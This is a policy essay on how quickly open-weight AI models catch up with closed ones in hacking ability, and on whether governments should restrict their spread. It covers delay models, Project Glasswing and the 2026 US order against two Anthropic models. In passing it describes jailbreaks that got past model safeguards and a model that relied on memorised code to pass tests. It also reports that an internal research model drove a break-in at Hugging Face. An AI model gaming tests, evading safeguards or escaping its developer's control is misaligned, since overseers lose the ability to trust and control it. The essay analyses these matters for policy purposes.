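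Kimi K3 also averaged only 17 steps of The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for the best US models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers had switched off the US models' outer safeguards, so ordinary users would have got less help from those models than the testers did.

The two results are compatible. AISI's gap measures how long ago closed models reached a given level, while the joint test compares scores at one moment. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Any open-weight model a few months behind them would have scored far lower in July, even if the lag was no longer than usual. AISI warned in its July study that its measured gap did not predict how soon open-weight models would match those jumps.

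By the end of the year, open models had largely caught up with the closed models of that spring. In December tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, a closed model released in June. AISI concluded from these tests that the gap between open and closed models had broadly held while both had become more capable. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which AISI had published a week earlier, reports that these two closed OpenAI models had already completed AISI's hardest network in every finished run. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete that network.

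Other measurements give similar or somewhat longer gaps. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on the research group Epoch AI's index of hacking tests. CAISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind in hacking but six months behind in general ability. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), gives a range of 3 to 12 months across different abilities.

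| Open-weight model | Source | What the tests covered | Closed models at the same level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI | Simulated networks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | CAISI | General ability | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Barry | Index of hacking tests | Best models of early 2026 | 6–7 months |
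| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | AISI | Better-protected networks | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4–5 months |

### Why the estimates differ

The variation comes partly from differences between the tasks. A short task mainly tests whether a model knows and can apply one technique. To attack a network, a model must also plan over many steps, keep track of what it has found and recover from mistakes. When a model stalls halfway through an attack, AISI can't tell whether the model lacked a hacking skill or the ability to keep a long project going.

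A model can also do well on a test because it has seen the material before. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes tests by the security company Irregular, in which GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that the testers had planted in open-source code. Code the model had memorised in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. Such a model's score may overstate how well it would do on a company's private software. Irregular also saw this behaviour in closed models, so it is unclear whether memorisation makes the gap between open and closed models look too small.

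The gap also depends on which dates one compares. A developer may use a closed model for months before launching it publicly, and Anthropic never made Mythos 5 generally available. Developers may also announce open-weight models before publishing the weights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical study of release decisions, reports that OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, its 2019 language model, 264 days after announcing it. It compares this with Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published 11 days after the announcement, and R1, whose weights DeepSeek published the same day.

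Hardware further delays anyone who wants to run the largest models privately. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, whereas the larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss can run on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A criminal without 64 chips has to use a hosted copy of Kimi K3 or wait until a smaller model can do the same work. The measured gap is therefore closest to the delay for a well-equipped group, and the delay can be longer for someone who wants a private copy on a laptop.

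### How abilities get around a restriction

Another developer can independently reach the same ability as a restricted model. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.AI built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, which came out two months earlier, and attributed all its gains to further training. A developer with a good base model may therefore be able to add hacking ability without paying for another round of pretraining.

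A competitor's closed model can also end a developer's lead. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, but Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of tests. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5's launch had not led to a catastrophe. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it doesn't show that the ability was harmless, because OpenAI hosted the model with safeguards of a kind that users can remove from an open-weight model.

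A company can also imitate a hosted model by sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. The company needs only an account, or someone willing to resell access. The host can ban the account, but the company can still train on the answers it has already collected. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor results on the Chrome flaws. If the hosted models refused to write attacks, a company copying them would have had no examples of attacks to learn from.

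If this hypothesis is right, a host's filters slow the spread of dangerous abilities as well as blocking direct misuse. The delay may be short, though. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out only three months after K3 and was much better at hacking.

Theft is the only one of these routes that gives someone the original model. A thief with the weights would not have to wait for a competitor to catch up and could remove the trained refusals. But a foreign intelligence service that stole the model might keep it secret, leaving most criminals and defenders to wait as long as before.

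Falling costs make misuse easier over time. In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner points out that the best models keep getting more expensive to train, while the cost of matching any given level of ability falls quickly. She estimates that an ability that once required a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years. Export controls on chips may slow the training of new models, but they can't recall weights that a developer has already published.

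Toner therefore distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of ability. The number of companies able to train the best model may stay small. But the ability to help a novice attack a power grid is a fixed level, and each year more people can train a model that has it, even if they can't train a frontier model. Toner compares this to a world in which nuclear weapons needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough soil to extract the uranium they need.

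### The adaptation buffer

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a dangerous ability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. A restriction can be worthwhile even if it is certain to fail eventually, as long as people use the delay to prepare. Toner therefore supports keeping new frontier models private for a while, but rejects the goal of withholding dangerous abilities from the public indefinitely.

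Developers can lengthen a buffer by delaying the release of the weights, and researchers can lengthen it by recognising earlier that a dangerous ability is coming. If researchers predict the ability six months before the first model has it, and open-weight models follow six months after that model, defenders have a year. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices recreate known pathogens, because OpenAI had written that its models were close to giving meaningful help with this.

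One objection is that defenders don't need a buffer, because they can always use a better model than the attackers have. Someone protecting a network with the newest closed model would face attackers using a model several months older. Toner thinks this can partly work in some cases. But even with a better model, hospitals still have to install updates and water plants still have to replace old equipment, and many defenders don't use the newest models at all.

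Toner also acknowledges that the buffer may be too short. AI could advance so quickly that several threats arrive together, or someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes existing open-weight models much better at hacking. In the second case there would be no buffer, because the weights would already be public. In hacking, the measured buffer is only 4 to 7 months, much less than the "months or years" Toner had in mind.

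Toner does not apply the argument to AI systems that escape human control. Such a system can do harm before its developer releases it. Commey recounts that OpenAI's investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face identified an internal research model, which was not available to the public, as the main driver. A gap between closed and open-weight models gives outsiders no time to prepare for failures like this one.

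### Who has to wait longest

The buffer is also longer for some groups than for others. A state agency may be able to steal weights, and a rich criminal group can buy access through intermediaries, while the IT department of a small hospital may have to wait until a comparable model is legally available and affordable. A restriction meant to slow attackers could then slow defenders more. Commey models this possibility with three groups: sophisticated attackers, defenders, and casual attackers who would use a dangerous ability only if it was easy to get.

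In the model, each group searches for a substitute, meaning any other source of an ability that is good enough for the group's purpose. It finds one at an average rate of *λ* per year, so the average wait is 1/*λ* years. The rate *λ* is the sum of the rates for the different routes. In an invented example, independent development contributes 0.5 a year, imitation 0.25 and theft 0.2, which gives a total of 0.95 and an average wait of about 1.05 years. If better security stopped all theft, the rate would fall to 0.75 and the average wait would rise to 1.33 years, a gain of little more than three months.

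To find the chance that a group is still waiting after *t* years, divide that time into *n* short periods. In each period, a group without a substitute has a chance of about *λt*/*n* of finding one. The chance that it finds none in any of the periods is

$$\left(1-\frac{\lambda t}{n}\right)^n,$$

which approaches $e^{-\lambda t}$ as the periods get shorter. Now let *q* be the capability that a group gains from the model or a substitute. If the developer withholds the model, the group's expected gain at time *t* is *q* multiplied by the chance that it has found a substitute. If the developer publishes the weights at the start, the group has the whole *q*. Publication therefore adds

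$$q - q\left(1-e^{-\lambda t}\right) = q\,e^{-\lambda t}.$$

Commey uses illustrative rates of 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. Casual attackers have few other ways to get the ability, so their rate is close to zero.

| Time after publication | Added for sophisticated attackers | Added for defenders | Added for casual attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.62*q* | 0.70*q* | Nearly *q* |
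| 1 year | 0.39*q* | 0.50*q* | Nearly *q* |
| 2 years | 0.15*q* | 0.25*q* | Nearly *q* |

After one year, sophisticated attackers would have had a 61% chance of finding a substitute without the publication, so it adds only 0.39*q* to their expected capability. Defenders would have had a 50% chance, so they gain 0.50*q*. Both gains shrink with time. Casual attackers gain almost the full *q*, because they would otherwise still have almost none of this capability.

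The first two columns could support an argument that withholding a model hurts defenders more than sophisticated attackers, but the last column favors withholding it. Suppose *q* is the same for everyone, and each unit of capability does as much good in defenders' hands as it does harm in sophisticated attackers' hands. After a year, counting only those two groups, publishing has a net benefit of 0.50 − 0.39 = 0.11 units. That benefit disappears if casual attackers do more than about a ninth as much harm with each unit as sophisticated attackers do.

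The ranking of the first two groups could also be wrong. Commey gives an example in which defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and attackers at 0.2. After one year, publication adds 0.82*q* for attackers and 0.22*q* for defenders. In another example, defenders are slower than attackers, but the model is five times as useful for attacking as for defending. Publication again adds more for attackers, 0.68 units compared with 0.61 for defenders.

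A restriction is hardest to justify against a government that already has an equivalent model. Withholding another one may deprive that government's targets of a tool without weakening the government itself. Commey concludes that control is worthwhile in that case only if it prevents enough casual misuse and lasting harm to outweigh what defenders lose.

Commey also compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions: keeping the model permanently on a controlled service, giving it to selected defenders before publishing it, publishing the weights with safeguards, and publishing them with minimal restrictions. Each policy came out best in some combinations. Publishing with safeguards won most often, in 43.6% of them, because Commey assumed that even removable safeguards deter many casual attackers. Permanent control won in 18.3%, but when Commey allowed the assumptions to vary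 more widely, that share rose to 32.3%, almost level with publishing with safeguards. These shares reflect the chosen assumptions and are not probabilities that a policy is right.

Nobody has measured the rates. AISI's 4 to 7 months is the time between two models' releases, not the time a particular group needs to obtain and use an equivalent. Commey lists other unknowns, including how many attackers would act only if a model were freely available and how long defenders take to turn access into protection. The calculation is useful mainly because it shows what a developer would have to estimate before claiming that a restriction delays misuse.

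The model assumes that substitutes appear at a constant rate, which fits hacking poorly. Under that assumption, a group still waiting for a substitute is as likely to get one in the first month as in the seventh. But if most substitutes come from open-weight developers who trail by about half a year, few will appear in the first months and many will appear at around the same time. The restriction matters most before then, when publication would add almost the whole *q* for everyone without another source. Once the new open-weight model is out, publication adds little for anyone able to run it.

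### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to use those months for defence. On 7 April 2026, it announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, a programme that gave about 50 selected organisations access to the model so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic expected similar abilities to reach less careful people before long. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet security requirements.

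Commey's model gives the chance that a head start like this works. Let *μ* be the rate at which the selected defenders deploy their protection, *λ* the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and *τ* the time until the developer publishes the model. The defenders have to finish before both of the other events. The chance that they finish in a tiny interval *dt* around time *t* is $\mu e^{-\mu t}dt$, and the chance that attackers still have no substitute at that moment is $e^{-\lambda t}$. Multiplying the two and adding up over the whole window gives

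$$\int_0^\tau \mu e^{-\mu t}e^{-\lambda t}\,dt = \frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right).$$

Suppose defenders need half a year on average, so *μ* = 2, attackers have Commey's rate of 0.95, and the window also lasts half a year. Then the chance is

$$\frac{2}{2.95}\left(1-e^{-2.95\times0.5}\right) \approx 0.52,$$

or about 52%. There is a 25% chance that attackers find a substitute first, and a 23% chance that the window ends before either side is ready. Changing the assumptions shows what helps most:

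| Average time defenders need | Length of the window | Chance that defenders finish in time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 weeks | 7% |
| 6 months | 6 months | 52% |
| 6 months | 1 year | 64% |
| 6 months | Unlimited | 68% |
| 3 months | 6 months | 74% |
| 2 years | 6 months | 18% |

Doubling defenders' speed helps more than doubling the window, or even keeping the model private permanently. The two-week case resembles Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3, which gave vetted security partners access two weeks before the weights were released, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is enough time to look for serious problems, but few organisations can repair much of their software that quickly.

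Anthropic never scheduled a release of Mythos Preview's weights, so how long its restrictions delayed misuse depended on when competitors released similar models. Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights in August, less than five months after Glasswing began. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in an Anthropic analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that Glasswing had given defenders a head start, but that similarly capable models "have now arrived". GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself, and simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their tests. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, so its warnings deserve some caution, but its account of when such models arrived is close to what AISI measured.

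#### What the defenders fixed

The selected organisations found flaws quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 serious ones, and that progress now depended on how fast people could check, report and repair them. Some large organisations could keep up. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reported that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as an older Claude model had found in a comparable scan of Firefox 148. The internet company Cloudflare found about 2,000 bugs in its critical systems, 400 of them serious.

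Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself. By its May update, quoted on longform.social, it had reported 530 serious bugs to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Several maintainers said they had too little time, and some asked Anthropic to slow its reports.

The backlog had grown by November. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record, with only 217 marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities, so some of their work was dismissing reports.

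VulnCheck's count leaves out much of what Glasswing achieved. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the public record covers only the open-source flaws Anthropic reported itself. It omits fixes that companies such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly make to their own products. Mozilla's 271 repairs alone outnumber the 217 in the record. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) put the number of verified flaws at 129,000 or more in October, but that figure counts flaws found rather than fixed.

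In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that participants had patched almost nothing and that Anthropic withheld the details. Keeping unrepaired flaws secret is reasonable, because publishing them would help attackers. But it also prevents outsiders from calculating the most important figure, the share of dangerous flaws that defenders repaired before GLM-5.3 appeared.

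A fix protects people only after they install it, and publishing it can expose everyone who hasn't. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this in autumn 2026 in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before the updated browser reaches users. GLM-5.3 used these fixes to develop working attacks on all six Firefox versions tested, at a computing cost of about $1,000 each. Preparation cost more than $100,000, and similar attempts on Chrome failed. Both browsers now send out updates weekly, but the fastest attack took only 12 hours to develop. In Commey's formula, *μ* should therefore measure the time until users have the update, which can be much longer than the time needed to write the fix.

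#### Who was left out

The first 200 or so organisations with access to Mythos Preview included makers of software that billions of people use, so many outsiders benefited without having access. A small clinic gets the repaired version of Firefox, but no help with a program that a local contractor wrote for it years ago, because nobody with access had a reason to examine that program. Many open-source maintainers received reports of flaws but lacked the staff to deal with them.

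Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its programme for verified security workers and created three levels of access, which let more vetted teams use its models with fewer safeguards. But GLM-5.3's weights had been public since August, so attackers could download a strong hacking model without applying to anyone before these teams got wider access to Anthropic's. The teams could have downloaded GLM-5.3 too, as Hugging Face had done with GLM-5.2.

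## Should governments try to stop the spread?

Anthropic could decide who used Mythos Preview, but it could not control when Z.AI would publish a comparable model. A government can bind every developer in its territory, and an agreement between governments could bind nearly all developers worldwide. Some researchers therefore want governments to pursue nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI capabilities from spreading beyond a small set of trusted holders. The term comes from nuclear policy, as do many of the arguments for and against it.

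### Chips, weights and safeguards

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make one of the fullest cases for nonproliferation in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They think great powers can deter each other, but that threats may not stop "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states. They therefore argue that governments should limit what rogue actors can do.

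Governments would start with chips, because few companies can make the ones that train and run leading models. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track these chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names the buyer, owners would report every resale, and inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records. Chips could help verify their own locations by timing signals to and from known landmarks. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a round trip between a landmark and a chip takes two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. A chip could also switch itself off if it detected that it was in the wrong country.

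They want model weights secured well enough to stop well-funded terrorists and disloyal employees. They consider protection against the most capable states implausible, and think that attempting it would drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on. They worry more about publication than about theft by a rival power, because publication gives the model to everyone. They propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist.

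The third part is safeguards on hosted models, including filters and identity checks. Hendrycks and colleagues would add mandatory government testing, since much of the knowledge about weapons of mass destruction is secret. They prefer legal liability to licences because the best safeguards change too quickly for regulators to prescribe. If someone used a model to cause a catastrophe, the law would presume that its developer was partly responsible.

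None of these measures is a guarantee, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not ask for one. They recommend several imperfect layers and say that nonproliferation "is not a permanent solution to malicious use" but gives governments time to make society more resilient. To refute the proposal, critics therefore have to show that the delay is too short or its drawbacks too great, not just that the controls sometimes fail.

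### When there may be no defence

A more extreme argument for control concerns technologies that no society could withstand. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Keeping the discovery secret would fail, because other physicists would eventually make it too. Governments could ban glass, but pieces of it would remain everywhere. Punishment would deter most people, but Bostrom thinks that more than one person in a million may be willing to cause mass destruction whatever the consequences, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion.

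The only general protection left would be to watch everyone closely enough to stop attacks while people are still preparing them. Bostrom describes a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones around their neck, and AI looks for suspicious behaviour. It would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's economic output. He acknowledges that it could also protect a despotic regime from rebellion.

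Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that technology will eventually reach a level at which the devastation of civilisation is extremely likely, unless countries greatly strengthen policing or global governance. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in economic output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He doesn't say whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it's unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

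If an AI model let any user start a deadly pandemic with household materials, almost any delay would be worth the inconvenience to honest users. But the hypothesis does not show that such a model is coming. Hacking is a weak candidate for a comparable threat, since programmers can repair flaws and restore most systems. Biology is a stronger one, but an attacker still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and society can intervene at each of these steps, which are absent from Bostrom's example. For biology, Bostrom himself suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that not just anyone could buy a synthesis machine.

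Bostrom's argument also depends on timing. He calls restricting materials a great way to reduce some threats, but useless once the ingredients are everywhere. The same applies to model weights once they are published. The argument can support a ban on publishing a catastrophic model, but after publication it supports only better defences or surveillance of the people who might use the model. It gives little support to a permanent ban when a defence is just slow to arrive, because Bostrom accepts that a vulnerability closes when affordable protection appears.

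### Restrictions that have to keep tightening

Toner's main objection to nonproliferation is the falling cost of any given ability. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability takes 10,000 chips today, and that the number falls by two-thirds every year. After *t* years it takes

$$\frac{10{,}000}{3^t}$$

chips, which is about 3,300 after one year, 120 after four and fewer than two after eight. Inspectors could begin with a few large data centres, but would end up having to search homes. The real rate is uncertain, and running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. Toner calls export controls on chips useless against someone with eight of them in a basement, though she finds them more realistic as a way to limit how many companies can train frontier models.

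Toner reads Hendrycks and colleagues as wanting to prevent access indefinitely. Their proposed ban on publishing AI models with expert-level virology skills has no end date, which supports her reading. But their remark about gaining time is close to her own position. She observes that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, turn out to want only a delay of a year or two, which she would accept.

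Kapoor and Narayanan take the objection further in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that real enforcement would require limits on open-weight models and even on access to capable hosted ones, and that it could lead to government control over which research people may share. They ask advocates where they would stop, and whether, for instance, they would restrict the movement of researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues do name one limit, the abilities of an expert virologist, but a government could add other abilities each time a new model showed an unexpected one.

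Kapoor and Narayanan list three features that make an intervention "extraordinary" and therefore harder to justify: acting on harms that nobody has yet observed, burdening people who did not cause them, and bypassing normal lawmaking. By this standard, they consider export controls on chips modest and short government tests before a release even more modest. Licensing all capable models would have at least the first two features.

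Restrictions also concentrate power. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall of *Scientific American* that he doubts American limits could stop capable models from spreading and questions leaving the most powerful ones with a few companies. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China about 15%. If nobody published weights, countries that can't train their own leading models would have to rely on a foreign host. The high cost of training already concentrates power, and a ban on publishing weights would remove one of the main ways to avoid that cost.

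In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) takes more seriously the possibility that AI is an abnormal technology. He admires Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AI with electricity and the car, but points out that cars "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". A model that writes its own code might help build a better model, which then builds a better one. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, Thompson concludes that AI has dangerous abilities even its developers don't foresee, and that this justifies stopping companies from selling some products. They reply that he doesn't specify which restrictions he means.

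Thompson's point about surprises is a strong argument for testing models before release, because nobody can prepare a specific defence against an ability that nobody has noticed. It is a weaker argument for lasting restrictions, since testing reveals the ability and other developers will probably reach it within months. Toner's objection about falling costs is much weaker for self-improving AI, because the danger there lies in the most advanced projects, which need enormous numbers of chips. But limits on who may use a finished model would do little about this danger, since a system can misbehave inside the company that built it.

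### Uranium and encryption

People on both sides of this debate cite the history of nuclear weapons. Bostrom wrote in 2019 that only nine states had them and that no terrorist group was believed to. Hendrycks and colleagues partly credit export controls for the rarity of nuclear catastrophes. But secrecy did little to stop the spread. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the United States did, and Bostrom cites a historian who judged that without spies it would have needed only another year or two. Even those who knew how a bomb worked found it difficult and expensive to make enriched uranium or plutonium.

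Kapoor and Narayanan go too far when they write that AI has no equivalent to uranium as a physical bottleneck, because it has a similar one while a model is being trained. But once training ends, anyone who has the model's weights can copy them without training it again, whereas every bomb needs its own supply of uranium. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights take up 2.8 terabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second can download in a little over six hours. Ordinary people also lose little when governments withhold weapons-grade uranium, but AI chips and models have many legitimate uses.

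The critics prefer to compare AI to encryption, the mathematics that keeps messages secret. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and proposed that it always have a way to read private messages. It also opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Protesters printed encryption code on T-shirts. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

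That history is a good guide to how hard it is to recall published software, but not to how dangerous AI is. Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. A criminal can hide behind it but can't attack a power grid with it, whereas an AI model can carry out much of an attack itself. The comparison also fails for hosted models. Nobody could switch off encryption software remotely, but in June 2026 the US government found that it could easily switch off an AI model that way.

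### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order on advanced AI. According to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, after industry leaders objected, he had dropped a plan to give the government 90 days to review the cybersecurity of frontier models. The final order allowed 30 days and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing or clearance before release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June.

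On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals from using two of its models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it shut both models down for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

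The letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials told Anthropic about a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards, which the company traced to the report by Amazon researchers. Anthropic said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Other models could do the same work, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, which no American order could have switched off.

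The order baffled many experts. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who could not understand why a government willing to sell advanced chips to China would keep the British from using an American model. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing Mythos as too dangerous for the public. The security researcher Peter Girnus wrote that if a company keeps calling its product a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

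The government eased its controls in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". His statement is hard to reconcile with an executive order that had ruled out mandatory approval four weeks earlier.

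Anthropic had meanwhile trained the filter that blocks Amazon's technique. It also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and to tell it quickly about serious jailbreaks. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began work on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The draft scale has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
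- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much skill and effort it takes to use
- how easily others could find it

Amazon's technique would score low on the first.

*Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, attributes the reversal partly to similar capabilities remaining available elsewhere. That is plausible, but the government also got a new filter and closer cooperation, so the order may have worked as pressure on the company, though nobody has shown that it prevented an attack.

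#### Great reach, little precision

One letter made two models unavailable worldwide within hours. Being able to shut down a hosted model this quickly would be very valuable if the model had a proven catastrophic flaw, and nothing comparable exists for open weights. But the letter cut off spies, foreign cancer researchers and Americans alike. A host could apply a more precise order only if it already knew who its users were. It would have to collect identity documents from hundreds of millions of people in advance, which would put their privacy at risk.

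The order's legal basis was also uncertain. American export law covers "deemed exports", in which someone in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreigner there. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, doubts that using a hosted model counts as a release, because the user receives answers but not the weights. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. The department might reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. However, the same rules do not treat giving someone a program in machine-readable form as a deemed export, even though an expert could, with much effort, reconstruct the original code. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the government's authority plausible. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

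The department had also cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, according to Harvard Law Review, but it applied the order to people from every country. It did not explain which military uses the models made possible.

The same order could not have recalled an open-weight model. Anthropic could obey because it ran the computers, but a criminal with a downloaded copy would have ignored the order. The export rules would also have been an obstacle, because they exempt software that is already widely available. A Biden administration rule of January 2025 would have controlled some model weights, but not published ones, as a LessWrong essay also called *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May. An order could still forbid an American company to publish weights in the future.

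### Where governments can still intervene

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a place that many users must pass through and that a government can reach.

| Chokepoint | What a government can limit there | Ways around it |
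|---|---|---|
| Chips and the machines that make them | Training frontier models, running very large ones | Smuggling, older chips, renting abroad, more efficient methods |
| Cloud services | Use by people without their own hardware | Foreign providers, private machines |
| Download sites | Distribution of weights and altered copies | Other sites, direct sharing |
| Companies that sell access | Individual users and requests | Less careful sellers, false identities |

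The best evidence is on chip controls, and it is mixed. Gomes reports that between October 2024 and May 2025 one smuggling network used false shipping papers to move at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips before US authorities dismantled it. If a chip costs roughly $30,000, that is more than 5,000 chips, probably enough to run dozens of private copies of Kimi K3. The case shows that smugglers can evade the controls and that the authorities sometimes catch them, but it doesn't show what share they catch.

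Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) notes evidence that export controls limit the computing power available to Chinese companies, although they did not stop DeepSeek from building very competitive models. Wessner's *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026) likewise concludes that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure a lasting American lead. We can infer little from either finding about terrorists, who need only run a model that someone else has trained. According to figures that Gomes cites, the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024.

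Some critics of chip controls would rather focus on the companies that provide access. *You Can't Export Control the Future*, a paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, emphasises cloud services, identity systems and monitoring. This approach has some promise for open-weight models too, because many people use them through an intermediary. Hall cites a Mozilla report that, in August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, were Chinese and open-weight. Every request on OpenRouter passes through companies that could screen it.

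But these companies have to do the screening, and users can avoid them. Tools such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run smaller models on their own computers, where nobody screens anything. Gomes argues that strict limits could push more people towards such unmonitored use. In a survey he cites, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned AI tools. This suggests that ordinary users break inconvenient rules, but it is weak evidence about attackers, who avoid monitoring anyway.

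#### Washington and Beijing

American rules also can't stop a foreign developer from publishing weights. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) observes that most capable open-weight models are Chinese. After allegations that the developers of these models had distilled them from American ones, some American officials suggested restricting them, which prompted an industry campaign against such limits. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, published by Tech Policy Press, agrees with the campaign that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argues that developers of open-weight models should have the same duties to reduce risk as everyone else. A US ban would stop law-abiding American companies from using the models, but copies would remain everywhere else.

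The Chinese government could do more, because it can stop developers from publishing the weights. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) points out that President Xi called for "security and controllability" as well as openness in July 2026. In October, Beijing proposed its own export controls on AI. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the proposal as a signal that China could cut off the supply, rather than a decision to do so.

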